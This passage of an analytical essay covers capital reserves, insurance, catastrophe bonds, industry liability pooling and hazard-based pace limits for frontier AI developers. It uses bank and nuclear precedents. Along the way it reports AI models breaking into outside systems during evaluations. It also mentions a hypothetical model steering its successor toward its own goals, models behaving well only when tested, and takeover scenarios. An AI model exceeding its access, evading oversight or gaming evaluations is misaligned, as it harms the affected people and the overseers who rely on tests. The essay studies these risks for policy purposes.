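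*Solvency capital requirement and the claims development result* (2018) compares four ways to calculate the requirement for claims that take years to settle. The simplest counts only the first year's excess, which is 50 in this example. The second adds the 10 for higher expected claims but leaves out the increase in the risk margin. Neither provides enough capital to restore the insurer's balance sheet after a bad year. The paper recommends the third method, which also includes the increase in the risk margin. The fourth, based on the standard formula, requires too much capital if the insurer's model is correct.

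A one-year rule can therefore take account of a longer period. But the paper assumes that a bad year only changes the numbers in the insurer's model. If the model itself turns out to be wrong, as it might after a new kind of catastrophe, the insurer can't use any of the four methods to work out how much capital is enough.

### Models tuned to lower the requirement

A company that calculates its own capital requirement has a reason to prefer models that produce low numbers. JPMorgan's "London Whale" losses are an example. In January 2012, the bank's investment office exceeded its value-at-risk limit on a large portfolio of credit derivatives. The bank then approved a new model that cut the office's reported value-at-risk by about half, and the traders kept adding to their positions. They eventually lost more than $6 billion.

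The bank's own inquiry found that a spreadsheet behind the new model divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made prices look half as volatile as they were. The error was apparently accidental, but people rarely look hard for errors that give them the answer they want. US Senate investigators also found emails in which staff discussed changing models to lower the bank's capital requirement. American and British regulators fined the bank more than $900 million.

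Evidence from many banks supports the same conclusion. Economists Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied loans in Germany after banks there began using their own models to set capital. The models predicted fewer defaults than occurred. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew the loans were riskier than their models indicated.

Insurers can also choose to use relief measures for long-term business. Grochola and Schlütter (2023) studied 49 European insurers and found that these measures made a large difference to reported solvency and that less solvent insurers were especially likely to use them. The measures are legal, and some of these insurers may have good reasons to use them, but two companies with the same reported solvency ratio may not be equally safe. The standard formula isn't necessarily more reliable. *Solvency II Calibrations*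 (2016) argues that the formula's settings for shares are flawed enough to produce biased and erratic capital requirements.

Regulators have responded by limiting how much a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement. Under the Basel Committee's 2017 reforms, a bank that uses its own models must count at least 72.5 percent of the risk-weighted assets that the standard method gives. If the standard method gives 100 and the bank's model gives 50, the bank has to use 72.5. This reduces the incentive to use a model that understates risk, but it also penalises a bank whose low estimate is correct.

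Bank supervisors also check trading models against results. They count the days on which losses exceed the model's daily value-at-risk at 99 percent. Over 250 trading days, an accurate model should produce two or three such days. If a bank has ten or more, the multiplier that converts its value-at-risk into a capital requirement rises by a third. Supervisors can't check an insurer's yearly 99.5 percent figure this way, because they would need centuries of results.

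## Capital, insurance and liability rules for AI developers

Insurance and bank regulators mostly deal with losses that a company could pay if it held enough capital. An AI developer can cause losses far larger than everything it owns. Several recent proposals would make developers hold reserves, buy insurance or pay for each other's disasters. Most could cover a $10 billion loss, but only those that draw on taxpayers or the whole industry could cover much of a $1 trillion loss. None would pay anything after a total loss. Their value therefore depends mainly on whether they make developers more careful.

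### Why a developer that can't pay takes too much risk

A company is judgment-proof if it could not pay in full for the damages it might cause. Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion and has a 1 percent chance each year of causing an accident that costs other people $1 trillion. A safeguard that costs $2 billion a year would halve that chance, preventing an average of $5 billion of harm a year. But the owners can lose only their $100 billion. To them the safeguard is worth 0.5 percent of that, or $500 million a year, so they turn it down.

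The same arithmetic gives the owners a reason to hurry. If an earlier release would earn an extra $2 billion and raise the yearly chance of the accident from 1 to 1.5 percent, the owners gain $1.5 billion on average and everyone else loses $4.5 billion. The owners lose nothing more once damages exceed $100 billion, so a $10 trillion accident deters them no more than a $1 trillion one.

Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage, and the Covid-19 pandemic cost the United States about $16 trillion (Friedman 2025, *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*). In October 2026 Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), which is barely enough to cover Katrina's damage and less than 1 percent of the pandemic's cost to the United States.

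### A reserve that depends on the model

One response is to make developers hold more capital. A 2026 scheme borrows from the Basel rules for banks, which require more capital for riskier assets. Each developer would hold as capital a percentage of its token revenue, which is what customers pay for the text its models read and write.

| Type of model | Reserve, as a share of token revenue |
|---|---|
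| Narrow system with more than 80 percent of its outputs formally verified | 1–3 percent |
| General model that has passed standard evaluations and outside attacks on its safeguards | 5–10 percent |
| Highly capable, autonomous model whose reasoning nobody can verify | 20–35 percent or more |

Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, which is $68 billion at a yearly rate. If all of it came from tokens sold on top-tier models, the reserve would be roughly $14 billion to $24 billion.

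Such a reserve would cover a $10 billion loss, but so would Anthropic's existing cash. If the company funded the reserve from that cash, its owners would have no more to lose than before. The benefit is that the money would still be available after a disaster. Anthropic has promised to spend about $800 billion on computing, six times its cash, and its suppliers would compete with the victims for whatever was left. A reserve that only victims could claim would keep that money out of the suppliers' reach.

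The reserve increases the owners' potential loss only if they have to put in new money, and even then not by much. In the earlier example, another $24 billion of capital raises the safeguard's value to the owners from $500 million to $620 million a year, still far below its cost of $2 billion.

The yearly cost of holding the reserve is a better incentive. At the midpoint of each range, Anthropic would hold about $19 billion in the top tier and $5 billion in the tier below. If capital costs 10 percent a year, moving down a tier would save about $1.4 billion every year, whether or not a disaster happened.

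The percentages are only illustrations and aren't derived from a ruin tolerance, unlike the capital requirement in Solvency II. Token revenue is also a poor measure of danger. A model that a company gives away or uses only internally earns nothing from customers, so it would require no reserve. OpenAI's agents had no paying customers when they broke into other companies' systems during an evaluation in July 2026.

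### What insurers will cover now

A company normally buys insurance against losses it can't afford, but insurers are withdrawing from AI. CSIS cites an April 2026 report that American state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. More than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. A few specialists sell explicit AI cover, with maximum limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer.

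Many older policies still cover some AI losses by accident because their writers didn't consider AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* calls this "silent-AI exposure". For example, a law firm whose AI tool invents a court case might be able to claim on its ordinary professional policy. Insurers charge nothing for this risk and may be underestimating it. Trout and colleagues report that nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's of London think their customers manage AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses says it has mature controls for autonomous agents.

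AI developers have little insurance compared with what they might owe. Semafor put OpenAI's coverage at up to $300 million, though accounts of the figure differed. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and its insurance didn't cover the full amount, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Anthropic has also made uncapped promises to reimburse others.

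Anthropic disclosed these promises in the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026 for its planned sale of shares to the public. The company warned that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It added that a single insurer or the whole industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). The prospectus has more than 90 pages of risk factors. They include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

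A prospectus is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, because companies list every risk they can think of to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. The warning about insurance is more informative because it matches what insurers are doing. A $50 million policy would cover 0.005 percent of a $1 trillion loss.

### When insurance makes a company safer

Insurance can make the judgment-proof problem worse. Suppose an insurer agreed to pay the whole $1 trillion in the earlier example and charged the same premium whatever the developer did. The safeguard, which was worth $500 million to the owners without insurance, would then save them nothing. Economists call this loss of incentive moral hazard.

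If the insurer can check whether the safeguard is in place, it can charge a fair premium of $10 billion a year without the safeguard and $5 billion with it, so the developer comes out $3 billion ahead by paying for the safeguard. But no owner would buy this policy voluntarily, because the company would pay $10 billion a year to avoid an average loss to itself of only $1 billion. This is why several proposals make insurance compulsory.

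*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it. Trout argues that insurers can contribute most where other pressures to be careful are weak. These pressures are weaker when accidents harm bystanders, who can't punish a company the way customers can by no longer buying its product. In AI, competition weakens these pressures further because companies race for market share and can copy each other's safety research.

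An insurer can inspect a company, set conditions, refuse cover, pay for safety research and lobby for stricter laws. But insurers have undercut each other, settled for box-ticking and encouraged customers to hide information. Trout therefore recommends a narrow mandate rather than a broad one with low limits. A few leading developers would have to buy cover from a single specialised insurer for catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. The mandate would bar "pure captives", insurers owned by the only company they cover, since they would bring in no outside money or scrutiny.

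Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, though the company didn't fund the study. The argument draws on economic theory and past cases, and nobody has yet measured the effect of insurance on AI developers. The evidence from cyber insurance, probably the closest precedent, is mixed. CSIS writes that insurers' requirements determined what corporate security looked like in practice, but that insurers never developed the means of verification they needed to control the risk as well as price it.

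### Nuclear liability and federal reinsurance

Private insurers wouldn't fully cover the first civilian nuclear reactors either. The American Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined $60 million of private insurance per reactor with $500 million from the government, and capped total liability at the sum of the two. Congress later replaced the government's share with a charge on the rest of the industry. Today the money comes in two layers:

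- The operator of each site has to buy $500 million of cover from a pool of insurers.
- If an accident costs more than that, the owners of every large reactor in the country contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments.

Together these provide about $16 billion. The industry owes nothing above that amount, and Congress has promised only to review the accident and decide what else to do for the victims.

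The second layer gives each operator a financial interest in the safety of the others. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect each other's plants, partly because one careless company could cost them all money. The insurers' pool also sends out its own safety engineers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed and inspected the plants throughout, so it is hard to say how much safer these arrangements made them.

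The American fund has never faced a very large claim. Three Mile Island led to payments of about $71 million. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, the Japanese government estimated compensation and clean-up outside the plant at about ¥13.5 trillion, or roughly $120 billion, more than seven times the American fund. Japanese law put no cap on the operator's liability, but the operator had arranged only ¥120 billion of cover and couldn't pay the rest, so the government had to advance the money and took control of the company.

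*Reinsuring AI* (2025) adapts this precedent to AI in three tiers. Developers of frontier models would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry-run pool would absorb recurring losses short of catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure extreme losses. CSIS also wants Congress to prepare a layered federal backstop for catastrophic losses that private insurers can't absorb.

Federal reinsurance is the only proposal that could fully compensate the victims of a $1 trillion disaster, since that is roughly 3 percent of annual US output. But a cap could prevent full compensation. The federal terrorism insurance programme, one of the models for the three tiers, covers losses only up to $100 billion a year.

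Public money also weakens the incentive to be careful, because a company that expects a rescue has less to fear from a disaster. The government could correct this by charging for the full expected loss, which is $10 billion a year for a 1 percent annual chance of a $1 trillion loss, and halving the charge for a developer that halves the risk. But it has a poor record of charging for risk. Insurers pay nothing in advance for federal terrorism cover, and the flood programme has long charged many homeowners less than their risk justifies. *Reinsuring AI* also proposes making cover depend on eligibility criteria that the government could adapt over time. If the premiums were too low, the government would have to rely mostly on those criteria for safety.

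### An insurer that the developers own

Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it insures. The oldest American example is the Philadelphia Contributionship, which Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752. Trout, Dattani and Kvist write in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that it encouraged people to build in brick and improved firefighters' equipment. In 1781 it stopped insuring houses with trees in front, because they got in firefighters' way. Three years later a group of homeowners founded a rival that would cover such houses for an extra charge. The rival priced the risk sensibly, but competition also lets customers avoid an insurer's conditions, which helps explain why Trout wants a single insurer for AI catastrophes.

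Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist, who all work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, propose such a mutual for frontier AI companies in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026). It would enforce safety standards, review members' incidents and pool safety research. Members would fund the mutual, which could cover losses up to the amount they had paid in or promised to add. Because each member would be paying for the others' accidents, they would have reason to insist on strict standards. They would also understand the technology better than an outside insurer.

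The main difficulty with a mutual insurer for AI developers is that a handful of members is too few to spread a large risk. Suppose it has five members, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of a $50 billion loss. Fair premiums would total $2.5 billion a year, so the fund would need 20 years to save enough for one claim. The chance of at least one claim in those 20 years is about 63 percent. The members would have to put in far more at the start, agree to pay extra after a disaster, or buy reinsurance.

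If all five members used similar training methods, several might suffer the same failure at once. A mutual of companies racing each other might also set standards too weak to inconvenience any of them. A government that made membership compulsory would therefore probably need to approve the standards.

### Catastrophe bonds priced by a safety index

Insurers already pass some hurricane and earthquake losses to investors through catastrophe bonds. Reti and Weil (2026) propose similar bonds for AI in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, an essay for the magazine AI Frontiers. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, and the developer would pay them a yearly coupon, like an insurance premium. If a specified disaster happened, the investors would lose some or all of their money, which would go towards the damages.

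The coupon would partly depend on a safety index, which independent assessors would calculate from audits and evaluations of each developer. A safer developer would pay less. Reti and Weil assume that investors lose an average of 2 percent of their money a year. Because that figure is very uncertain, they add four to six times that amount to attract buyers, which brings the coupon to 10 to 14 percent.

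If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, these coupons would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil call this a floor and think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years. At the initial size, the bonds would hardly affect a developer's decisions, because even if a perfect safety score halved a $10 million coupon, the saving would equal about 40 minutes of Anthropic's revenue.

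The bonds also need a precise definition of the disaster that triggers payment. Waiting for a court judgment against the developer is accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to resources above some threshold, allows fast payment but may turn out to be harmless. Paying when the whole industry's losses pass a set amount avoids arguments about which company is to blame, but careful companies then share the cost of losses caused by careless ones. Reti and Weil suggest combining these triggers, for instance by setting the money aside as soon as a technical failure occurs and paying it out after a court confirms liability.

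Reti and Weil argue that if nobody buys the bonds at a plausible price, the risk may be higher than developers or regulators assumed. But investors who own technology stocks may refuse the bonds even if they think an AI disaster is unlikely, because a disaster would probably also cause AI companies' shares to collapse, and they would lose money on both at once.

### Making competitors pay

Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes that the rest of the industry pay whatever the liable developer can't. Each company's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated from inputs such as computing power, model size and revenue. American states have a similar system for insurers. When one fails, they charge the others to pay its policyholders.

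Suppose the earlier example has five developers, each worth $100 billion. An accident that costs $1 trillion would now take everything from all five. The $2 billion safeguard at one company would reduce the expected loss of each company's owners by $500 million a year, or $2.5 billion in total. The five companies would therefore gain by paying for it together, although none would gain by paying alone. They would have to agree on how to share the cost, and if two of them refused, the safeguard would no longer be worth the money to the other three.

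Friedman expects companies to respond by monitoring each other, sharing safety technology and agreeing on common standards, with an exemption from competition law if necessary. Competitors would pay only after a developer had exhausted its own money, so that it would not rely on theirs. Friedman notes that the bankrupt developer might have been close to an important safety advance, or that less scrupulous companies might buy its assets. Requiring competitors to start paying once the developer's losses reached a fixed amount, too small to bankrupt it, would avoid this, and the developer could repay them over time.

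The formula for dividing the cost needs work because it relies on computing power, model size and revenue, which measure how big a company is more than how careful it is. A developer that doubled its spending on safeguards would owe as much as before, so the formula would do little to reward that spending.

The scheme also makes each member more likely to be ruined by another member's disaster, so Chen and colleagues' result on pooling very heavy-tailed losses applies. For an ordinary insurer, that is a reason not to pool. Friedman proposes using this exposure to make companies monitor each other, but if the monitoring failed, one accident could bankrupt every leading developer. In the example, victims would still receive at most half of their losses, and probably less, because the disaster would also lower the value of the surviving companies.

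### How far the money would go

The table compares these sums with two hypothetical losses.

| Source of money | Share of a $10 billion loss | Share of a $1 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|
| First catastrophe bonds, $350 million to $500 million | 3.5–5% | about 0.05% or less |
| Top-tier reserve for Anthropic, $14 billion to $24 billion | All | 1.4–2.4% |
| A fund the size of the American nuclear one, $16 billion | All | 1.6% |
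| All of Anthropic's cash, $131 billion | All | 13% |
| Five developers worth $100 billion each | All | 50% at most |
| Federal reinsurance without a cap | All | All |

After a total loss, every entry would be zero.

### Pricing a loss that nobody will claim

No insurer will pay a claim for a total loss, so insurers have no financial reason to lower the premium for a developer that reduces only that risk. Premiums can help reduce it only if total losses share causes with smaller disasters that insurers do pay for.

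Mills reports that, according to the prospectus, four of Anthropic's models gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. One found a password, gained administrator access, changed settings and read someone's personal information. An insurer that had to pay for such incidents would demand stronger isolation of models during testing, which would probably also make it harder for a more dangerous model to escape.

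But Anthropic found no evidence that these models pursued goals of their own or tried to evade oversight. Better isolation might not stop a future model that behaved well until it was capable enough to defeat the safeguards. Insurers would have no earlier, smaller claims to learn from, and the model's developer could qualify for a low premium until the disaster.

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who helped design the bond proposal, has argued that courts should award punitive damages when a developer caused limited harm but could easily have caused harm too large to compensate. If one escape in 1,000 would have led to a $10 trillion disaster, a court could add $10 billion to the damages for each escape. The developer would then pay for the risk of the larger disaster while someone could still collect the money. Nobody knows the true ratio, so the court would have to estimate it by judgment,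 as an insurer without data would.

### Setting premiums without past claims

Insurers have no past claims from AI catastrophes on which to base premiums, so Carpenter proposes that they price imagined disasters instead. Trout and colleagues suggest using the results of safety tests, much as cyber insurers can use simulated break-ins. But they think cover in the billions for AI agents is possible by 2030 only if insurers cooperate on data, standards and testing. They expect the most extreme losses to need a mutual insurer, catastrophe bonds or government support.

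A premium can reward safety even if it is inaccurate. Suppose an insurer charged $20 billion a year for a risk that warranted $10 billion, but correctly halved the premium for a developer that halved its risk. That developer would save $10 billion a year, which is more than enough reason to buy the $2 billion safeguard. The incentive comes from the discount, and to set the discount an insurer needs to know which of two developers is safer, which is easier than knowing how dangerous either one is.

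Developers may also learn to improve test scores without becoming safer, as banks did when they adjusted their models to lower capital requirements. Continuous monitoring would make this harder, but it would require more access to developers' systems than insurers have now. CSIS counts insurers' lack of information among the most basic reasons AI is hard to insure.

### Companies that can afford the rules

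A reserve of $24 billion would leave Anthropic with more than $100 billion in cash, but a start-up might be unable to buy a compulsory insurance policy at all. These rules could therefore protect the largest developers from competition. Reserves that rise with revenue burden small companies less than a fixed minimum amount of insurance, but a small company can build a dangerous model before it earns much. If a developer can't show that anyone would pay for the harm it might do, there is a good case for keeping it out of the most dangerous work, even if that reduces competition.

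Larger companies might treat premiums and reserves as ordinary business costs, in which case the rules would bring in money without making anyone safer. An insurer can prevent this by refusing to cover developers that lack particular safeguards, and when cover is compulsory, refusal can shut down the activity. CSIS describes how the United States and its European allies used this power against Iran in 2012. Nearly all major oil ports required tankers to carry liability insurance, so once sanctions cut off insurance for shipments of Iranian oil, most of the world's tankers stopped carrying the oil.

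This would give an AI insurer a power close to licensing, although voters can't remove its managers and it has no duty to consider the public interest. Its financial interest in safety ends at the limit of its policy. In the earlier example, an insurer that covered the first $50 billion of a $1 trillion loss would save an average of $250 million a year if the developer bought the $2 billion safeguard. Together, the developer and insurer would gain only $750 million, so neither would have enough reason to insist on it.

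## Limiting hazard and pace when money cannot absorb the loss

Capital can't lower the ruin probability below the floor set by the hazard of total loss. A regulator who wants a lower floor has to limit the hazard or the pace of the development that creates it. In the second half of 2026, forecasters, economists, AI companies and members of Congress proposed ways to do this. A cap on the hazard would limit the right quantity, but nobody can measure it. Regulators can more easily check whether a developer meets limits on computing power, speed or capability, but a developer that meets them can still be dangerous.

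### A cap on monthly risk

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project set out four ways for the US government to slow its AI companies down:

- Pause improvements to the most capable models, for instance by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers.
- Set minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research.
- Let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
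- Cap the existential risk that each company may create, for instance at 1 percent a month, and have outside assessors judge it.

The forecasters consider the cap the best of the four if assessors can apply it well, because it slows companies down only where doing so reduces risk. Suppose a developer catches a model trying to train its successor to serve the model's own goals. A limit on computing power would leave that model running with fewer chips for research. Under a cap, the assessors would sharply raise their risk estimate, and the developer would have to withdraw or fix the model.

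The 1 percent comes from a worked example in which the cap cuts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover from 75 percent to about 40 percent. A 40 percent chance corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.51, or 0.95 percent a month for each of three companies over 18 months. If the cap stretched the transition to 30 months, keeping the chance at 40 percent would limit each company to 0.57 percent a month.

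The AI Futures Project admits that its cap is in one sense "enormously high". Over a year, a company at the limit would create more than a thousand times the highest risk that Britain's HSE accepts for a member of the public. The cap is that high because the forecasters based it on how much risk the United States could avoid on its own without falling behind China, rather than on how much risk people would tolerate. They also suggest relaxing the cap if China speeds up, which would let American companies create more risk just as Chinese companies were doing the same.

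### What the assessors would need to see

An assessor under this scheme would forecast the risk from a company's operations over a set future period, and the government would take a weighted average of several assessors' forecasts. Assessors would need the same access as an employee. Among other things, they would have to see tests of unreleased models and records of safety incidents, and find out whether the company had trained its models to look safer than they are. They would also want to know what the company planned to do if a training run produced a more capable model than expected, and who had the authority to shut a model down.

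The assessors would also need to agree on what they were forecasting. An AI takeover would probably happen in steps, so one assessor might count it from when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centre, and another only once a billion people are dead. The AI Futures Project prefers the early definitions, because a government might have lost the power to intervene by the time a late one applied, but it concedes that the early ones are vague.

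The nonprofit evaluator METR has come closest to this kind of work, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses the narrower question of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of that evidence, which had several plausible readings. Estimating the monthly chance of a takeover to within a percentage point would be far harder.

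Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. An assessor would want all of these figures, but none is a hazard rate, and there is no accepted formula for converting them into one.

The AI Futures Project expects companies to press the assessors for lower estimates, and doubts that it would be easy to build an institution that resists this pressure. Averaging the estimates makes the problem worse. Suppose three assessors put a company's risk at 0.2, 0.5 and 4 percent a month. The average is 1.6 percent, so the company fails. If it persuades only the third assessor to lower their estimate to 2 percent, the average drops to 0.9 percent and it passes. A government could also press the assessors to punish a company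 it disliked, and nobody could prove that their judgment was biased.

Events would rarely expose a bad estimate in time. If three companies each created a risk of 3 percent a month, three times the cap, the chance of a year without any catastrophe would still be about one in three.

### Safety knowledge as the reserve

Gan takes the cap as given and asks whether a developer could meet it in the time available. The model divides the danger much as Trammell and Aschenbrenner do. State hazard accumulates for as long as a model runs. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger model, and it depends on how far capability advances but not on how fast. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both:

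hazard per month = (h + k × pace) × e^(−S)

Here h is the state hazard per month, k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and pace is the capability gained per month.

Slowing down can therefore increase the total hazard. Suppose that running a model creates a hazard of 0.02 a month, and that advancing to the next one adds 0.1 however long it takes. If the advance takes five months, the cumulative hazard is 0.2. Taking ten months raises it to 0.3, unless the developer uses the extra time to learn how to make models safer.

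Safety knowledge (S) plays the same role for a developer as capital does for an insurer, but it takes longer to replenish. An insurer short of capital can sell shares within weeks, while a developer short of safety knowledge has to do research that takes months even with unlimited money.

### A ceiling and a deadline

Gan's regulator promises to keep the monthly hazard under a risk ceiling and to delay each level of capability by no more than 12 months compared with development at full speed. The deadline is 12 months because a foreign rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading country stopped.

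In Gan's calibration, which follows the AI Futures Project's scenario, the ceiling is a hazard of 4.9 percent a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. Whether both promises are possible then depends on a short calculation:

1. With no safety knowledge at all, operating the final model would create a state hazard of 2.82 a month, enough to bring catastrophe within about 11 days on average. That is about 57 times the ceiling.
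2. Dividing the hazard by 57 takes 5.8 halvings, since 2 to the power 5.8 is about 57.
3. With all computing power devoted to safety research, one halving takes 2.9 months, so the developer needs at least 17.2 months.
4. The transition takes 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows 12 more, so at most 30 months are available.
5. Safety research must therefore be at least 17.2/30, or 0.57 times, as productive as the calibration assumes.

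If the research is only half as productive, the halvings take more than 34 months and no rule can meet both limits. Pausing or reordering the research wouldn't help, so the regulator would have to accept more danger or more delay.

Even a productivity of 0.57 is optimistic, because a developer that spent all its computing power on safety for 30 months would never build the final model. Gan describes a plan that does build it. The developer does only safety research for 12 months, then follows its full-speed development path a year late. Computing power quadruples in that year, so capability research needs an eighth of the total instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. This plan requires a productivity of 0.69, mainly because a developer that is still advancing also faces step hazard and needs one more halving to offset it. Nobody has shown whether the two promises are compatible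 at productivities between 0.57 and 0.69.

| Plan | Productivity of safety research (assumed value = 1) | Risk of catastrophe | Customer services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 1 | 75% | None |
| 12 months of safety research, then all spare computing power to safety | 0.69 | 8% | 13% |
| The same plan | 1 | 2% | 13% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then spare computing power shared with customers | 1 | 8% | 4.1% |

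This plan cuts the risk from 75 to 8 percent with a loss of 13 percent of services over five years, but customers would get nothing for the first 30 months. The five-year loss is low only because services resume at full strength afterwards, with far more computing power. Few companies could go two and a half years without revenue while paying for their chips, so a government that wanted this plan would probably have to fund it. Even the plan with the smallest loss in the table would eliminate about half of the first two years' services.

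The table also shows how much uncertainty about productivity matters. A regulator who can rule out any productivity below the assumed value can choose the plan that gives up 4.1 percent, but one who can rule out only values below 0.69 needs the plan that gives up 13 percent. Experiments that measure how much safety research reduces hazard would therefore be very valuable, even if they made no model safer.

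### Judgments behind the numbers

Gan says plainly that none of these inputs is a measurement. The 75 percent, the 18 months and the one-year lead are the AI Futures Project's judgments, and the productivity of safety research is derived from another of its judgments, that regulation could cut the risk to 40 percent. Gan treated that regulation as a year's pause at the start and calculated that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. A productivity of 0.57 means 57 percent of that estimated rate.

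The danger may well be smaller. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. If full speed carried a 10 percent risk and the ceiling stayed the same, the final model's hazard would be about four times the ceiling. About six months of all-out safety research would then be enough, and a productivity of 0.21 might be sufficient. Gan instead lowers the ceiling along with the risk, so the required productivity stays at 0.57.

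Other assumptions matter as much. The plan works because lessons from early models keep protecting later ones. If half of that knowledge becomes useless as capability grows, research must be more productive than assumed for the plan to work. A slower transition, taking 36 months at full speed, would lower the minimum productivity required from 0.57 to 0.50, but the plan that puts all spare computing power into safety would reduce five-year services by 43 percent.

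The ceiling alone does not guarantee a low total risk. Three companies that stayed exactly at it for 30 months would run a 77 percent risk of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. The 8 percent figure comes from a simulation in which the hazard stays well below the ceiling for most of the period. A regulator who wants a guarantee also has to cap the cumulative hazard.

### Limits on computing power

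Rules on computing power avoid the need to estimate hazard, since auditors can check how a company uses its chips. A company could still evade these rules by paying a customer to generate training data and buying the results back, or by training on its own records of customer use, so the AI Futures Project would ban both. Auditors would also struggle to tell safety research from capability research. The project would therefore make companies publish everything they do with the computing power reserved for safety, so that any company that used it to advance capability would be helping its competitors.

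Such rules make the dates predictable but not the risk, while a ceiling does the opposite. If safety research were half as productive as assumed, Gan's ceiling would delay development by 25 months, more than twice what the deadline allows. Minimum shares of computing power would keep development on schedule, but the developer would have less protection when it reached each new model.

In the worst case, where safety research achieves nothing, these rules would increase the risk of catastrophe. The minimum shares in Gan's calibration would raise it by 5.4 percentage points, because companies would spend longer operating each dangerous model. Requiring companies to automate research with older models would raise it by 16.8 points, because most of the delay from that rule comes near the end, when models are most dangerous.

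Gan disagrees about when to slow down with the AI Futures Project, which cares most about the late stages, when AI could help with safety research. In Gan's basic calibration the earliest months matter most, because knowledge gained then protects everything that follows and the current model is still fairly safe to operate. A 12-month pause at the start, with the freed computing power going to safety research, cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent. Delaying the pause makes a real difference only if stronger models make safety research much more productive and early lessons also fade. Even then, pausing at once leaves a risk of 30 percent, compared with 27 percent for the best pause, which starts after nine months.

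Chips keep accumulating during any pause, and the AI Futures Project warns that this unused computing power could produce a very fast takeoff once an international agreement ended. In Gan's model, faster progress after an early pause lowers the risk, but only because Gan assumes that haste doesn't make each step more dangerous. If it does, the AI Futures Project is probably right to worry.

### Speed limits that change with the evidence

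Any fixed limit will look too strict or too loose once people know more. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a limit that a regulator revises as evidence arrives. In their model, people learn about a technology by scaling it up, which they can't undo, and by waiting, which postpones the benefits. The company developing the technology knows at least as much as the regulator and cares less about the harm. The regulator caps how far the technology may advance by each date, always at the level it would choose if it ran the development itself.

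They prove that no other rule gives a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the company privately knows and however large its share of the gains. To illustrate the main idea, suppose society would gain 10 from a new model if it is safe and lose 20 if it is dangerous, while the company would gain 10 or lose 2. Society should want the model only if the chance of danger is below 33 percent, but the company will release it if the chance is below 83 percent. If the company holds back voluntarily, its private information must be bad enough that society would want it to hold back too. The regulator therefore only has to stop the company from going too fast, and can do that without knowing what the company knows.

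They also prove that, among the rules with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator never has a reason to replace partway through. This matters for AI because companies will lobby to loosen a limit as soon as it costs them money.

But Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator has no fixed maximum for the probability of ruin. It weighs expected gains against expected harm, so a regulator who expected enormous benefits would set a high limit and accept a substantial chance of disaster, like the most permissive planner in Charles Jones's calculations. The limit also depends on how the regulator reads the evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause looks premature in hindsight, because people have since learned a lot from stronger models without significant harm. An adaptive limit would presumably have loosened for the same reason, although a good record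 with weak models is poor evidence that stronger ones will be safe. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

### Bank ratios with safeguards in place of money

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) keeps the structure of the Basel bank rules but replaces capital with safeguards. A developer that scales up faster would need stronger protection. Regulators would track this with three measures: the amount of computing power at risk, the hours testers have spent attacking the system, and a score for how reliably the system behaves as intended.

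The scheme covers the systems that companies use internally for research, testing and production, which a reserve based on token revenue would leave out. Companies would also report dangerous capabilities, signs of autonomy and security breaches to a government clearinghouse, which would pass the reports to specialists who could prepare defences. The aim is to notice when several companies are building up the same risk at once, which would not show up if models were reviewed one at a time.

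The weak point is that an hour of testing provides no fixed amount of protection, whereas a euro of capital absorbs a euro of loss, whatever caused it. If a regulator required 1,000 hours for a given amount of computing power and 2,000 for twice as much, testers might find nothing new in the second thousand, or they might all miss the same flaw. A company could also fill the hours with easy tests. The score for reliable behaviour comes closer to measuring what matters, but it would fail if a model behaved well only when it recognised a test.

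### Agreed limits on capability

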